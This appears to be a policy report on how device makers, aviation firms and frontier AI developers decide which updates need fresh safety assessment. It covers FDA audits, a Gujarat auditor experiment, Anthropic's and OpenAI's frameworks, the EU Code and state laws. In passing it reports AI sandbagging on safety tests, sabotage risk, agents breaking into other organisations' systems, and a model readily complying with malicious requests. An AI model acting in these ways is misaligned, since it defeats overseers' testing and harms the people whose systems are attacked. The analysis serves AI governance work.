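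### What FDA and FAA auditors can demand

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) brought US requirements closer to those of other countries by adopting the international standard ISO 13485. Since the rule took effect on 2 February 2026, FDA investigators have been able to inspect companies' records of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. They may also read records from before February 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a page of questions and answers.

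Most people who commented on the missing exemption asked the FDA to restore it, according to a passage from the final rule quoted in a forum post by LeBlanc (2024) in *FDA inspections*. The agency answered that manufacturers already have to give the documents the exemption covered to other regulators.

Internal audits are valuable because the company's own auditor may already have concluded that a letter to file was wrong. But a company that expects the FDA to read its audit reports may make them vaguer. FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* leaves open whether this will happen. It points out that many US companies already show these records to ISO 13485 auditors, so they are used to outside readers. But those auditors can't take enforcement action, so companies may have been more candid with them than they will be with the FDA.

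An older FDA policy adds some confusion. In a 2007 guide, the agency said it would not review or copy such reports during routine inspections. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) noted that the day after the new rule took effect, the guide was still on the FDA's website, updated with a reference to the rule. The law firm advises companies to expect requests for the reports.

Investigators now follow the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), a manual that makes change control one of six areas they must cover. In most inspections they need to examine only one element of each area. Change control includes purchasing changes and changes to the quality system, so an investigator could cover it without opening a file on an altered device. At a company with no history of inspections or equivalent audits, investigators must look at product and process changes. The manual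 also includes, as a general item, checking that the company assesses how changes affect its marketing authorisation.

An FDA investigator who reads a company's file and thinks it should have submitted a 510(k) can collect evidence, but needs the agreement of the agency's device centre before including that view in the written observations given to the company. Those observations also can't criticise the safety of a particular design, only the company's procedures and whether it followed them. These limits protect companies from one investigator's mistaken opinion. According to Ropes & Gray, the FDA still considers a failure to evaluate changes adequately before making them serious enough to justify enforcement.

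The FDA doesn't routinely inspect sites enrolled in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which outside organisations audit companies for several countries' regulators, but it can still inspect them if it has a specific concern. Under a 2022 law, it can also demand records before an inspection or instead of one. It could use this power to request a company's change log and letters to file. These would give it much of the information in the periodic lists that industry opposed, but only from the companies it asked.

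The FAA's access is at least as broad, but its auditors may find less about why a company called a change minor.

| | FDA, at a 510(k) manufacturer | FAA, at an ODA company |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | During an inspection, or remotely on demand | At any time |
| Internal audits | Open to inspection since February 2026 | The company must keep its audits of the ODA unit for five years |
| Record of why a change was minor | Letter to file | Not listed separately in the ODA rule, though the company's manual can require one |
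| Response to a wrong decision | The investigator needs the device centre's agreement to cite a missing 510(k) | The FAA can reverse a delegate's decision or suspend the ODA |

Problems with risk management were the most common finding in the first inspections under the new FDA rule, from February to mid-April 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*. This matters because change classification depends on companies' own risk assessments. But the new rule puts more emphasis on risk, so investigators may have found more problems because they looked harder.

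### The Gujarat experiment

Access to files is of little use if the auditor has a reason not to report what they contain. Notified bodies, for example, depend on manufacturers for their fees. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether removing this kind of dependence makes auditors more honest. They ran the experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, at 473 industrial plants around two cities.

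Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire certified auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

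The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
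- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant, these auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

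Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some false reporting continued. In the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

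The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, though they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit report in a given year, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results on false compliance.

### From pollution readings to judgements of significance

A second laboratory can check whether a pollution reading is correct, but no comparable measurement can show whether a change "could significantly affect" safety, so two honest and competent assessors may disagree. Many of the Gujarat auditors also seem to have skipped some of their measurements, which left a lot of room for improvement. The same reforms would therefore probably reduce wrong classifications by much less than 80 percent.

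But the conflict of interest exists even when there is nothing to measure. A vague test may even make it worse, because a lenient judgement is harder to prove wrong than a false reading. Credit ratings are also judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

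When the FAA later took turns with Boeing's ODA unit to issue airworthiness certificates, it reported comparable findings, which seems to conflict with the Gujarat result. The Gujarat experiment is still better evidence of how auditors behave when they don't expect a check, because Boeing's unit knew about the comparison and the Gujarat auditors under the old system didn't know that anyone would repeat their readings.

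Random assignment and central payment could apply to notified bodies with little change if there were enough qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work in the first year, while far fewer organisations can assess a new heart implant. Repeat checks could work if a panel agreed on the right class for some test files and mixed them with real ones. Paying assessors for accuracy would be riskier, because on real files with no agreed answer it would reward them for predicting the checker's opinion.

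None of these reforms would directly change self-classification, where a company employee decides and no outsider reads most of the files. A regulator could still redo a random sample of those decisions, but companies would have little reason to care unless it acted on the results. Gujarat's regulator had a record of doing so. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants in the study.

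## Classifying a model update under a developer's own safety framework

A catheter maker classifies its own changes but must apply a test the FDA wrote, whereas frontier AI developers usually write the test themselves. The leading companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will look for dangerous capabilities in their models and what they will do if they find them. A framework determines which updates get a full safety assessment, and the company can amend it at any time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued five versions of its framework this year (Anthropic, 2026). The latest, version 3.4 from July, was still current on 2 December. Laws in California and the EU add some duties, but developers still make the first decision about an update under their own rules.

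Suppose a company has released a model that is good at programming. Three months later, the company trains it further on harder programming problems and gives it a tool for running code on a remote computer. Customers will probably welcome both changes, but the changes could also help someone break into other people's systems. The company's staff have to decide whether their safety assessment of the original model still applies.

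### Anthropic's test

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, so the updated model would normally appear in the next report regardless of how Anthropic classified the update.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis explains how the new model's capabilities and tendencies affect the earlier conclusions. For a model that Anthropic uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself.

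The policy doesn't give a figure for "significantly" or prescribe a test. In practice, staff compare the new model's results with those of earlier ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with it in September, reports that the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and was at or slightly above its level in AI research. Anthropic therefore kept the conclusion of its August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, was low.

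The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy and approves deployment decisions that depend on the risk assessment. The officer and the chief executive give final approval to each Risk Report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

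If Anthropic decided that the programming update was not significantly more capable, the policy wouldn't require an analysis of it until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. The company might still publish a system card, as it did for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic compares an update with the most capable models whose risks it has publicly analysed. This helps prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed, because a series of unanalysed updates would all be compared with the same earlier models. The FDA treats small device changes in much the same way. But the models Anthropic uses for comparison may not include the one it is updating. A cheaper model could improve enormously and still fall short of the company's best, so it would need no separate analysis. That makes sense if the best model is already available to the same people with the same safeguards, but less sense if the cheaper one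 has weaker safeguards.

The test also fits the new tool less well than it fits the extra training. It applies when Anthropic deploys a model, and connecting a tool to a model that is already on sale may not count as deploying it. Loosening a safeguard doesn't make a model more capable. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next one, so outsiders might learn about a weaker safeguard only months after the change.

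A model can also become riskier without becoming more capable. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, but a test that measured only capability would have missed it.

### How Anthropic's trigger lost its numbers

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required the company to repeat its dangerous-capability tests whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.

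Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. To illustrate a year of progress, Anthropic's current policy uses the example of a developer that trains with three times as much computation and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, it would grow fourfold about every seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, as Anthropic defines it, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the tests would happen about every four months. Tests triggered this way automatically become more frequent as progress speeds up, as long as the developer can measure effective compute.

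The fourfold threshold also applies to the combined effect of small updates. If each of four updates increases effective compute by half, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they multiply it by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. The developer would therefore have to test the model by the fourth update.

The time limit covered changes that effective compute does not measure well. Further training or a better tool may need little computation but still make a model much more useful. Under the 2023 policy, the programming update would have been due for testing simply because three months had passed.

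In October 2024 Anthropic extended the limit to six months of accumulated improvements, saying that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) also discloses that its most recent tests at the time had finished three days late, which it said had let staff improve their methods for drawing out what the model could do. Under the new limit, the programming update would not have required a full assessment after three months unless effective compute had grown fourfold.

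The same revision dropped a safety margin. The original policy called for tests showing that a model was at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. With a test after every fourfold increase, a model that passed should still have been a factor of 1.5 short of the danger level at the next test. But Anthropic admitted that in one area its tests had not been explicitly designed to establish this margin. It couldn't predict capabilities confidently enough with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

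Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last to include the numerical triggers. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around periodic Risk Reports and judgements about individual models, and in May it refined the rule on when a model needs a separate analysis.

Anthropic had already found some of these judgements difficult. Earlier in February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because a company that writes the report by default has less to gain from deciding that a threshold has not been reached. The promise still required someone to judge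 what "clearly exceeding" meant.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers more kinds of change than Anthropic's rule. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create a new kind of threat.

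Section 3.2 applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI calls these covered deployments and gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts with some independence, that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if OpenAI only uses it internally
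- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if it means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update or a distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

A distilled model is one trained to imitate another, usually larger, model.

OpenAI would have to consider both parts of the programming update. The new tool could count as a significant new feature, and the extra training as an incremental update. Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" leaves out an update that staff expected to produce a large gain, although the general test would still cover that update if it had a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

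Under a footnote, if OpenAI has determined that a model doesn't cross a High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and quantising is storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. This presumption is reasonable for quantised models, which seldom become more capable, but harder to defend for fine-tuned ones, because companies often fine-tune a model to make it better at something.

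The presumption also applies less often than it did when OpenAI wrote it. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Safeguards for the High threshold should already be in place for such a model, so the main cybersecurity question for an update is whether it could reach the Critical threshold. An update could therefore make the model noticeably better at hacking without reaching a new threshold.

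OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. For covered models, the group only recommends whether to deploy and with which safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can reject that advice. The group can resolve an unclear case only if someone brings it forward, and a product team that is sure its update is minor will see no ambiguity to report.

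Covered models go through automated tests that OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 60 percent, the original model scored 35 percent and the updated one scores 48 percent. The group could conclude that the update hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts trying to use the model for an attack. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. The promise doesn't cover updates that the company considers minor.

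The people who run these tests matter as much as the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The April 2025 framework still appears to be in force. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it applied the existing Critical threshold to its Astra model.

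OpenAI has supplemented its safety framework with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements. The new document lists further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and integrations that materially increase risk, as possible reasons to update the company's report on a model. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs updating. It won't consider an update necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

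### Other developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies commonly cover when and how often to run tests, though each company has its own approach. The table summarises three other developers' 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | What prompts an assessment | What staff measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
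| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Results on early-warning tests, which have alert levels below the danger threshold | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta | Signs during development that a model's capabilities call for more tests | Performance compared with similar models, and skills relevant to particular threats | Senior managers |
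| xAI | Preparation for deployment | Benchmark results against fixed limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Staff responsible for particular risks |

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind also used numerical thresholds, aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It later replaced these thresholds with more general wording.

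xAI's limit on restricted requests measures how well the safeguards work, so it could reveal an update that made a model more willing to help with an attack without making it any more skilled. The triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly concern capability and could miss that update.

### Testing to find out whether to test

These rules are circular. A developer fully tests an update if its capabilities have risen enough, but testing is the main way to find out whether they have.

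Device makers also have this problem, since they assess a change's risks before testing it, but theirs is milder. An engineer who removes the coating from a guidewire can list most of the properties that might change, whereas a developer that trains a model on programming problems can't list every other skill that might improve.

The developers' main answer is to run quick tests first. This can break the circle, because the first test only has to pick out the updates that need a closer look, not measure the danger precisely. Suppose a company makes 40 updates in a year, four of which significantly increase capability, and an automated test detects 90 percent of such increases. If the test's errors are independent, it has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the four. If it also flags 10 percent of the other 36 updates, the company has to do about four unnecessary assessments.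 Lowering the score that triggers a closer look would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms, so the company has to decide how many delays it will accept.

The automated tests also have to come before the classification. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, every covered model goes through them, but someone must first decide that the model is covered. The circularity therefore remains for the updates that matter most here, the ones that staff assume are minor. The governance framework partly addresses this by listing the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for "lighter-touch" tests, since a release is easy to recognise without knowing anything about the model's capabilities. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests, and requiring them on every update would be a much stronger fix.

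Automated tests also stop detecting increases in capability once a model gets the top score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test material in training. It built a new version of the test with 20 newer flaws, and brought in experts to test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The most convincing evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold came from this slower expert testing, in which the model found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

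A low score can mislead too. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of working with it. A new tool can add to its abilities, so if staff tested the programming model without giving it access to a remote computer, the results are weak evidence of what it can do with one. A model might also deliberately underperform on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

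Developers also use forecasts. If capabilities rise smoothly with computation, staff can estimate in advance how much an update will improve a model and save the expensive tests for updates likely to bring it near a threshold. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis, and forecasts are least reliable when that happens. They would still be more useful if staff wrote them down before testing. OpenAI, for example, can't show that a gain was "unexpectedly significant" without a record of what it expected.

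A forecast can at least make a company act early. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. A day earlier, the company had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns the company's overall rate of progress and the other a single model. For the same reason, a forecast about the company's research can't settle how to classify a particular update.

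The third part of the developers' answer is a safety margin, which means that a company can treat a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened its controls on the model and did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, so the margin provided more than three weeks of extra protection.

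A margin helps only if someone has already tested the updated model closely enough to become worried. It can also slow development, as when OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra. A company facing a strong competitor will feel the delay more than the benefit, which is usually the absence of an accident.

### Numbers or judgement

Anthropic had good reasons to give up its numerical triggers. Effective compute is at best a rough guide to danger, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A fixed interval doesn't distinguish three months of minor fixes from three months of major advances. People who know the model can focus on the updates that look risky, and can respond to a surprise before the model reaches a numerical trigger.

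Numbers are much easier to check than judgements, though. Without a deadline in its policy, Anthropic could not have reported that its tests were three days late. If it now released an update without a separate analysis and an outsider disagreed with that decision, the two could argue indefinitely about whether the model was "significantly" more capable. The person who makes that judgement works for the company that wants to release the update. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write such judgements down. The company clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July, saying it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

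Aviation regulators combine judgements about a change's effects with fixed limits, such as the one on extra thrust. AI developers don't have a measure as good as thrust, but they can track the time since a model's last full assessment and count its releases. They could test every update automatically and fully reassess each model after a fixed period. Staff could order a full assessment earlier but could not postpone it.

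Anthropic's policy already works partly like this, because the next Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, even if the company wrongly decided that one needed no separate analysis. The weakness is that the reports are six months apart, so a misclassified update could be in use for most of its commercial life before Anthropic corrected the mistake in a report. Anthropic published its system cards for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 only seven weeks apart, on 22 September and 9 November.

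How a company classifies an update may soon affect whether it can release the update, as well as which reports it publishes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company that pauses new models but keeps improving its old ones has to decide how much it can change an old model before the result counts as new.

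## Meeting the legal duties that an updated model triggers

A frontier AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, but it still has to follow the law. The EU and California already require developers to report on some updated models, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing an update.

### When the EU Code requires a new report

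The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. The detailed rules on updates are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and other outside experts wrote its safety chapter. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Others must show compliance another way.

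By the time a signatory releases a model, it must normally give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been "materially undermined". Examples include:

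- one of the conditions listed in the report coming true
- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources, for example through further training, new tools or more computation for each answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a new development, such as a much better test method, suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

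This list covers more than the developers' own triggers do. For the programming update, the company has to consider the extra training and the new tool. It also has to consider whether the model has become more likely to help with an attack, even if it hasn't become more skilled. But the Code doesn't define "materially", so the company still has to make the same sort of judgement as a device maker deciding whether a change is significant.

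The conditions listed in advance could make that judgement easier to check. Suppose a company wrote that its reasoning would fail if the model could find unknown flaws in a major web browser. If a later version found such flaws, the company could hardly argue that its report was still adequate. But the company chooses the wording, and a vaguer condition, such as "a major advance in hacking ability", would leave much more room for argument.

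For a deliberate change, the company must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it makes the change available. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. It must give the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving the update internally. If the office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The office may therefore not read the full report until after customers have started using the updated model.

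The Model Report also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This gives the AI Office some warning of planned updates. This description resembles the change control plans that device makers can agree with the FDA, except that the AI Office doesn't approve it and the company can depart from it.

### Six-monthly reports and lighter tests

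Even without a material change, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It doesn't have to if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

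The exception for an imminent release saves the company from writing two reports close together. But once the new model is out, the old one may no longer be among the company's most capable, so the six-month rule may never apply to it again, even if many customers keep using it. The company would then have to reassess the old model only if it noticed that its earlier reasoning no longer held.

Companies must also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. The results help the company decide whether to do a full assessment. Trigger points partly solve the circularity problem, because staff can tell that a tool has been added or a deadline has passed without testing anything. Each company chooses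 its own trigger points but must justify them in the framework it gives the AI Office.

### Models that count as similarly safe or safer

The "similarly safe or safer" category lets a company do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than a reference model the company picks. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a Model Report at the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

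The company then compares the two models for a particular systemic risk. The newer one qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
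- The company knows of no other difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and explain in the Model Report how the model meets the conditions.

A model that qualifies as similarly safe doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and send the report to the AI Office. If a company wrongly classifies an update as similarly safe, it removes the outside testers who would have been most likely to notice the mistake.

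The benchmark condition is weak when a test is too easy. For example, OpenAI's Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a more dangerous successor could not score higher. The third condition should catch such a model if the company knows what has improved, but an unexpected gain might go unnoticed.

Small gains could also add up if each version became the reference for the next. A model that skipped outside testing probably cannot serve as a reference, because a reference model must complete the full assessment, but the Code does not explicitly ban it. A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped.

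### How OpenAI turns the Code into procedure

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The written case for accepting a model's risks draws on recommendations from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name the person or committee that decides whether a Model Report needs updating.

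In several places, OpenAI uses looser wording than the Code does.

| Point | The EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| New integrations | A material change in integrations can require an updated report | Gives the example of integrations that materially increase risk |
| Timing | For a deliberate change, assessment and report come before release | Report follows an assessment, with no deadline tied to release |
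| Six-monthly exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, tendencies and access to resources "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Lighter tests | Required at suitable trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

For example, if OpenAI gave a model a new tool without further training, the model's access to resources would have changed, so the Code's six-monthly exception would not apply. Under OpenAI's wording, staff could decide that the model's capabilities had not materially changed and skip the report. OpenAI may follow the Code more closely in practice, and the unredacted framework it has to give the AI Office may be stricter than the public summary, but outsiders can check the company only against what it publishes.

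### What the AI Office can do about a wrong classification

Companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give this information to the AI Office on request. It should include any decision that an update needed no new report. The Code doesn't require a separate record of each such decision, whereas the FDA requires one in the form of a letter to file.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office can act against a company that wrongly treated an update as minor, but it first has to find out about the update. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement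 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August, which included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

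Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. She didn't mention how companies classify updates, but the answers could still show how they use the "similarly safe or safer" category, because a model in that category needs no external evaluation.

### California's undefined phrase

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include practical information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

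The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report. One company could count any further training as a substantial modification, while another could count only an update that crosses a new danger threshold. The programming update might therefore need a report at the first company but not at the second.

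OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as its framework under California law, but it has no explicit test for a substantial modification. The closest provision is the rule on updating Model Reports, which OpenAI treats as equivalent to California's transparency reports. That rule applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

California does use a fixed number to decide which models the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any further training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then updates it twice, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ each time. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the second update brings the model under the law. Counting further training stops a company from staying below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. The threshold doesn't help classify later updates to a model that is already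 above it, or changes that need no training, such as new tools.

Updates that a company uses only internally don't need a transparency report. However, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

No California agency approves a company's classification. If a large developer fails to publish a required report, makes a prohibited false statement about risk or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The attorney general could argue that "substantially modified" has its ordinary meaning regardless of the company's framework, because the duty to publish a report is separate from the duty to describe a test for it. The company could reply that the legislature deliberately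 left the test to developers, and a court would have to decide.

A $1 million fine is tiny for a company of this size, but skipping the report saves little time, since California doesn't review the model before release. The company would be more tempted to skip the report to avoid publishing an embarrassing test result. A company can also revise its test, as long as it publishes any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

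California is unlikely to clarify "substantially modified" soon. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules on some of the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Its yearly review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what "substantially modified" means.

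### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

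New York's amended law closely follows California's but differs on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that developers will have to file disclosures with the state, report safety incidents and publish documents on how they manage risk, and that large developers will have the heaviest duties. The main duties also include publishing transparency reports on models, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. Because the two laws are so similar, a company will probably have to decide which updates need a report much as it does in California.

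The most important difference between New York and California for classification is that New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may be able to write a common test for when an updated model needs a report, which no California agency can do. A common test would let outsiders compare how different companies classify similar updates. Until then, developers will probably use the same internal test in both states.

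Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Federal law

Congress has not overridden these state laws or created a similar federal duty. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

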